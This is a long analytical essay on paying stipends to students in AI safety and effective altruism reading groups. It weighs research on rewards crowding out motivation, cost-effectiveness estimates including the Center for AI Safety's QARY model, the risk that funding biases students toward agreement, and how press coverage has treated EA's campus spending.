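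*Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (Lepper, Greene and Nisbett, 1973) reports a well-known experiment with nursery school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. The researchers promised some children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave a third group nothing. One to two weeks later, they put the pens out during free play. Children who had been promised the certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had received it as a surprise. Expecting a reward reduced the children's interest in drawing, and students who sign up for an advertised stipend also expect a reward.

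Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 experiments on rewards and motivation in a 1999 meta-analysis. In most of them, researchers rewarded some participants for an activity, then left everyone alone and measured how long they carried on. Rewards for completing a task, the closest category to a completion stipend, reduced this time by 0.36 standard deviations. About 64% of unrewarded participants carried on for longer than the average rewarded one. Praise led people to carry on for longer, and tangible rewards had a smaller negative effect on university students than on children.

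Cameron, Banko and Pierce disputed this in a 2001 review of 145 experiments. They found that rewards reduced interest only under certain conditions, chiefly when the task was already interesting and the reward did not depend on how well people did it. When the task was dull, rewards increased the time people later chose to spend on it. The two sides disagreed about how much the negative effect matters outside the laboratory, but both accepted that it occurs with enjoyable tasks and that rewards can't reduce interest a person doesn't have.

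In a reading group, payment risks weakening the motivation of the most promising students. Someone who already reads about AI safety for fun meets the conditions for crowding out, because they find the activity interesting and expect to be paid for turning up. A student who has never thought about the subject has no existing interest to lose, and may develop one while earning the stipend.

An experiment on exercise supports the second possibility. In *Incentives to Exercise* (2009), Charness and Gneezy paid university students to visit a gym eight times in a month. After the payments ended, the students still went more often than they had before the experiment, mainly because those who had rarely exercised had started to. The gym resembles a reading group in that people choose to go and often stop, though reading about AI is not a physical habit.

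The amount paid also matters. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave 160 students at the University of Haifa a 50-question test. Everyone received a fixed fee, and some also earned money for each correct answer.

| Payment per correct answer | Average correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekels (about 3 US cents) | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
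| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

People did worse with the tiny payment than with none, and better with the larger ones. In a second experiment, pairs of school pupils collected for charity door to door. Unpaid pairs raised 239 shekels on average, pairs paid 1% of the total raised 154, and pairs paid 10% raised 219. Even the pairs offered the larger payment raised less than those relying on goodwill alone, which suggests that stipends could backfire for groups that appeal to altruism. The same pattern appeared in the British literacy classes, where paying £5 a session lowered attendance.

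These results are a reason to avoid token payments, such as a $20 gift card for eight weeks of reading. They are less relevant to a stipend of several hundred dollars. Most of the undermining experiments also lasted under an hour and measured what people did soon afterwards, whereas an organiser wants to know whether a student is still interested a year later. In the survey, 44 ML Safety Scholars graduates said they had come to see AI safety as more important. This gives no sign of widespread crowding out, although the survey could not show how they would have felt without the $4,500.

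It is therefore reasonable to worry that stipends will crowd out motivation, but mainly among keen students. Paying only students who request the stipend would largely avoid this, since those happy to attend unpaid could choose not to request it.

### Giving people a reason to agree

George Rosenfeld argued in April 2022 that EA's new wealth could cloud its members' judgement. People who joined earlier had given up money and some social standing, so most had thought hard about whether the ideas were right. Rosenfeld imagined a first-year student who reads a free book about EA and learns that EA organisations fund students who start groups devoted to longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority. The organisations will pay for the student's time and fly them to conferences around the world. That student would have little reason to look for flaws in longtermism,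 or to leave if unsure.

Rosenfeld had spoken to several organisers who were not convinced of longtermism but pursued the funding anyway. Rosenfeld also cited psychological research in which financial incentives changed people's moral judgements, and thought the danger was greatest in longtermist work, because its philosophy is complex and people seldom find out whether their projects have succeeded. Much of AI safety has the same difficulty. A student who reads that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe has to weigh arguments about systems that do not exist yet, and a mistaken conclusion may go uncorrected for years.

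A completion stipend is a much weaker incentive than the one Rosenfeld described. It rewards attendance, so a student who finishes the course thinking AI risk is nonsense receives the same $500 as one who finishes convinced. The rewards for agreement come later, as paid fellowships, jobs and invitations, and are also available to graduates of unpaid courses. MacAskill shared the worry that people would come to believe whatever helped them get funding, but guessed that excessive deference to people with a reputation for being clever was a bigger threat. First-year students in unpaid groups can also defer to an impressive facilitator.

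Students may still feel some pressure to agree with the funder. Rosenfeld noted that people who accept a grant can feel an unspoken expectation to share the funder's views, and may find it harder to criticise the funder in public. Rosenfeld suggested making clear, where appropriate, that grants do not depend on agreement. A reading group can easily do this by stating in writing, before the course starts, that payment depends only on attendance and preparation.

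Scher had considered a related objection, that paying people to read moral arguments is odd and could look like an attempt to convert them. Scher's remedy was good facilitation. A facilitator can thank participants who criticise EA and present the readings as ideas that some smart people find convincing, but that participants are free to accept or reject. Yale's facilitators told participants something similar in their first meeting. Scher admitted this was only a partial answer, because participants' friends and family never hear the facilitator and may learn only that a group is paying students to study its beliefs.

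## Is it a good use of money, and how does it look?

A group that pays everyone who finishes will spend most of the money on students who would have finished anyway. Suppose a stipend of s dollars raises the completion rate from p0 to p1. The group pays everyone in p1, but only the difference, p1 − p0, finishes because of the money. Each additional graduate therefore costs:

s × p1 / (p1 − p0)

Suppose a course has 100 students, 71 of whom would finish unpaid, about the same proportion as finished AGISF in 2021. If a $500 stipend raised the number to 85, the group would spend $42,500, of which $35,500 would go to the 71 who would have finished anyway. The 14 additional graduates would cost about $3,040 each, six times the stipend.

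The cost per additional graduate rises quickly if the stipend has a smaller effect. Raising the completion rate from 71% to 81% would cost $4,050 per additional graduate, and raising it by only five points would cost $7,600. Stipends are better value in groups where more students drop out. Raising the completion rate from 46%, the rate in Scher's winter course, to 60% would cost about $2,140 per additional graduate. The formula leaves out organisers' time and any good applicants the stipend attracts.

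Need-based aid is usually cheaper by this measure. If each recipient gets $500 and half would not otherwise have finished, each additional graduate costs $1,000. In the invented course, this aid would cost less per additional graduate than the universal stipend even if many recipients didn't need it, as long as more than about one in six did.

### Whether one career change repays the stipends

In response to the cost objection, Scher suggested that one person choosing a high-impact career would justify considerable spending on beginners. Scher's *We should be paying Intro Fellows* cites a survey that asked EA organisations how much funding they would have given up to keep their most recent hire. The median answer ranged from $77,000 to $307,000 for a year of that person's work. Scher did not calculate the benefit of stipends because so much was uncertain.

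At $3,040 per additional graduate, roughly one in 25 would have to become such a hire to repay the stipends within a year at the low end of that range, or one in 100 at the high end. Fewer would be needed if some stayed in the field for a decade. But the reading group would deserve only part of the credit, since these careers also need later training, and organisations may overestimate the value of people they have just chosen to hire.

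The more serious objection is that the additional graduates may be less committed than the average graduate. The Georgia Tech organiser expected the most committed members to provide nearly all the value, and thought they would probably have joined without a stipend. If so, the average graduate's chance of changing career is a poor guide to the chance for someone who needed $500 to reach week eight. That person would also have attended some of the meetings unpaid, so the stipend adds only the remaining weeks. One in 25 looks optimistic for this group, and one in 100 is easier to believe, though nobody seems to have measured the rate.

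Scher later commented that a risky way of reaching more students isn't worth much if university groups already reach about 80% of the students they want, but it may be if they reach only 20%.

In 2022, MacAskill made a broader case for spending on recruitment, estimating that about $200 million spent on the EA movement had generated more than $30 billion in potential donations, a return of 150 to 1. But he put Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune alone at $24 billion, and it disappeared that November. MacAskill had said the return looked very good even without FTX, but a few billionaires dominate the average, so it is a poor guide to what another $500 will achieve in a student reading group.

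### The Center for AI Safety's model

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety tried to quantify the value of programmes that train future researchers. Its unit was the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

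For each participant, the model multiplies the quantities that turn a student into useful research:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

Scientist-equivalence combines the odds of different careers with a weight for each: 1 for a research scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or PhD student. The total covers 60 years of research. Research counts for 20% less with each year of delay, on the theory that early entrants do more to shape a young field. A programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

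The Center illustrated this with an imaginary $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, starts research in two years and continues until year 60. With no discounting, that gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student. If they would otherwise have done nothing relevant to safety, the programme gains 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million. Realistic careers and discounting gave these results for the actual programmes:

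| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (for high school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |

The high score for undergraduate research stipends does not support completion stipends, because the research stipends paid for research experience. They went to students who had found a place on a machine learning safety research project. The student group in the table was expensive and included PhD students, who will start producing research sooner. ML Safety Scholars scored badly mainly because the Center thought it did little to change what participants would later work on.

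The model also compares each programme with no programme, but an organiser deciding whether to pay stipends needs to compare the same course with and without them. Stipends for the 63 graduates of ML Safety Scholars came to at most $283,500, and Woodside thought about half of those graduates could not have taken part without the money. If that half accounted for half the benefit, then by a rough calculation the stipends bought 3.2 QARYs, or about 11 per $1 million, compared with the programme's average of 19. The rest of the programme cost under $50,000 and would have produced about 70 QARYs per $1 million.

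None of these figures is very reliable. The Center said that most of its inputs were quick guesses, many of them second-hand, which it then adjusted for consistency. It also found that switching between two plausible views about which research matters could change a programme's value a thousandfold. The ranking is somewhat more reliable than the totals, because several of the guesses affect every programme in a similar way. But the student group still ranked first under very high discount rates and joint last under very low ones.

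### Other uses for the money

One commenter under Scher's post thought reading group participants were "a weird place to start" and preferred paying tutors, offering prizes or rewarding people for recruiting others to EA jobs. Scher also wanted to pay facilitators, so the disagreement was about paying participants.

Paying facilitators would cost less. At $30 an hour, about what the Center for AI Safety paid, a facilitator who works three hours a week for eight weeks costs $720. Paying five participants $500 each for finishing costs $2,500. Unlike a participant's stipend, which affects only its recipient, a good facilitator affects the whole discussion. It is unclear how much better a paid facilitator would be than an unpaid one. The closest evidence is about the students who run groups. Open Philanthropy judged the difference between its paid and unpaid organisers to be "substantive, not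 enormous".

A prize costs the same no matter how many people enter. A group could offer $500 for the best criticism of one of the readings, which would reward careful thought and show that disagreement was welcome. But a student who needs wages can't rely on winning, and the students with the most free time would have an advantage.

The Georgia Tech organiser preferred to give larger sums to committed members who run groups, so that they had more time to organise. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* likewise describes university groups as able to greatly increase the number of students entering the field, but liable to fall apart without strong organisers. In summer 2026, EA's *Opportunities Board* listed Pathfinder, a selective programme that gives mentorship and funding to organisers of university AI safety groups. The board also listed a ten-week AI safety research fellowship in Massachusetts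 that paid $15,000, enough for 30 stipends of the size Penn gave its readers. Funders can choose organisers and fellows based on their past work, which is rarely possible with beginners.

Even payments to organisers have become less common. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid undergraduates in the United States $21 to $27 an hour to organise groups part-time. It decided to end these stipends after 2024, for AI safety groups as well as others, but kept paying for group expenses such as food and retreats. *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group* calls the decision difficult because the stipends had real value. One reason for ending them was that organisers already had to explain unusual ideas, and would be better off not having to defend their pay as well.

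### How the spending looks to students

That announcement drew on the April 2022 post in which Rosenfeld, who later joined Open Philanthropy, warned about EA's new wealth. Rosenfeld had started hearing objections to EA's spending more often than objections to its ideas. People asked why a movement devoted to cost-effective charity was buying transatlantic flights and sending privileged students away for the weekend. Some critics were committed members, and one was a sympathetic student who might otherwise have been more involved.

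Rosenfeld thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile, but worried that it looked wasteful and self-serving and would put off the people who took the original message seriously. Students who came to EA through global poverty were especially likely to be confused to hear that the movement had more money than it could use well. Rosenfeld put the cost of saving a life at roughly $5,000, enough for ten $500 stipends.

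A few months earlier, Michael Chen, another organiser, had the same thought about Penn's stipends. Chen found it "a little odd" that a group focused on effectiveness would pay people to learn about it when no other student group did this. Newcomers might wonder where a student club got the money, or whether it was a cult, although Chen noted that cults usually take money from their members. The Georgia Tech organiser shared Scher's worry about what participants' families would think.

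Others thought frugality could look worse. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied to Rosenfeld that EA's earlier reluctance to pay for retreats, student groups and salaries had seemed like a sign that members did not take their ideals seriously. He said their own cost-benefit analysis favoured spending, but they held back, perhaps to act the way altruists are supposed to. Ben West, who was hiring at the time, said candidates asked much more often why salaries weren't far above the market rate than why they were so high. Scher thought payment made a course more prestigious, though the Georgia Tech organiser doubted that an introductory course demanded enough to earn much prestige.

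These replies support stipends less than they seem to. Job applicants expect a salary and benefit from a larger one. Hubinger was judging EA as an insider who already knew its cost-benefit reasoning, and a first-year student who sees a poster doesn't have that context.

Harvard's EA group paid all expenses for its spring 2022 retreat and asked participants how uncomfortable the spending had made them, on a scale from 1 to 10. Among the 18 who answered, the mean was 3.1, the median 3 and the most common answer 1. Nobody mentioned money when asked what they thought of the retreat or how to improve it, and several of their suggestions would have cost more. One person gave a 9 but may have read the scale backwards, since the same person praised the arrangements and scored 9 for wanting to be part of EA.

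The survey suggests that generous spending did not alienate the students who came. But it could not reach students who had stayed away because of the spending, and they were the ones Rosenfeld was worried about. A free weekend is also a more familiar perk than cash for reading. One commenter on Rosenfeld's post complained that the discussion relied on anecdotes and called for a proper survey of newcomers and outsiders. A group could run a survey about stipends cheaply by showing students two versions of an advertisement and asking what they thought of the organisers.

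MacAskill took the middle position in May 2022, calling for "judicious ambition". He agreed that extravagance repelled morally serious people, particularly on campuses, and thought their reaction was reasonable, because living cheaply and giving money away is harder to fake than a claim to care about others. In his view, most of the embarrassing cases were avoidable and came from carelessness or flippant talk about money. But he warned that failing to try useful things was a less visible mistake than wasting money, and possibly a more likely one. He wanted people to spend money on trying things out and learning from the results. Penn's experiment fits that advice, except that other groups learned little from it because no account was published.

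In the comments on Open Philanthropy's announcement, Habryka rejected the idea of cutting useful payments for the sake of appearances. He argued that organisers would now find it harder to explain themselves, since instead of saying that they paid people because it was cost-effective, they would have to say that paying people would be cost-effective but outsiders found it strange. He thought people respected consistent principles and distrusted those who managed their image.

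Another commenter replied that an organiser's main job is to attract people, so a payment that puts them off is less cost-effective to begin with. This is the better argument about participants' stipends, because their main purpose is to attract and keep students. Habryka's point is still a reason not to hide the stipends, and a group that pays them should be willing to explain them to anyone who asks.

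### Making a stipend seem less strange

Chen suggested that a group's advertisement describe the questions students would discuss and mention the stipend near the end, instead of inviting them to earn $500 while learning about EA. Rosenfeld similarly advised groups to explain why an activity matters and say that they don't want cost to keep anyone away, rather than give the impression that rich people will pay for it.

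A Penn facilitator reported that some participants had asked why EA would pay them to learn about it. The facilitator told them that student groups sometimes lead people into important careers, and said they generally responded well to this explanation. But these participants had already enrolled, and anyone put off by the advertisement would not have heard the explanation.

Chen's own group gave out charity gift cards, which let recipients choose which charity gets the money. Students earned them for referring a friend or applying for career advice, rather than for finishing a course. The cards make it harder to accuse the group of buying support, and they suit a movement that promotes giving. They also cost less than they appear to, because the money still goes to charity. However, they don't help students who need to replace lost wages, and they have no obvious connection with an AI safety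 course.

Groups also give away things that seem normal on a campus. Scher pointed out that free books also use money to teach people about EA, with much less risk to its reputation. Dinner at a meeting also attracts little suspicion. Among cash payments, need-based aid probably looks best, because American students already know what financial aid is. When Open Philanthropy ended stipends for undergraduate organisers, one commenter asked for a need-based exception, with hourly pay capped at normal student wages.

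### Press coverage

Journalists have written mainly about payments larger than reading group stipends. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post story by Nitasha Tiku reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, reported that Open Philanthropy's new fellowship could pay a student leader "as much as $80,000 a year". The fellowship could also provide $14,500 for health insurance and $100,000 a year for the group's expenses. The story also mentioned free bubble tea at a Stanford information session. Its subtitle, as quoted in *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, described a "billionaire-backed movement" that was recruiting college students.

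Open Philanthropy staff responded that $80,000 was for someone organising full-time in an expensive city, and that most student organisers got far less. They gave one American group's budget as typical: about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for a retreat. Tiku had written "as much as", so the figure was accurate, but it was the one readers were likely to remember. Rosenfeld had warned that a single conspicuous decision could define the whole movement.

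34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (April 2026), which reported on Penn's revived EA club, was also critical of money in student recruitment. It described the Atlas Fellowship, which in 2022 offered scholarships of up to $50,000 to 100 teenagers, and Non-Trivial, which gave high school students $2,000 to $10,000. A former Non-Trivial participant who now does AI safety research said its worksheets felt as if they "indoctrinate you into an ideology". A former co-president of Toronto's EA club had quit because she disliked feeling "instrumental". The old Penn club, which had paid its readers in 2021, had emptied out by 2024 because its organisers had all graduated or taken leave to work on AI safety, which a funder might count as a success.

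The political setting has become more hostile since then. Nolan and Forlini (2026) described Trump administration officials attacking EA as part of their case against AI regulation in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. That November, eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) noted accusations of cult-like behaviour, the impression Chen had joked about five years earlier.

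The criticism most relevant to stipends came from the left. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argued that AI safety money circulates within a self-selecting community through conferences, think tanks and fellowships. It reported that Coefficient Giving made nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million in 2025 grants to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, compared with about $150 million for global health and development. An AI safety group can avoid some of the awkwardness Chen described by not presenting itself as a charity movement. But if it uses a grant from the same funders to pay every newcomer, it gives Jacobin another example of this circulation. Paying a student who would otherwise be at work is much easier to defend.
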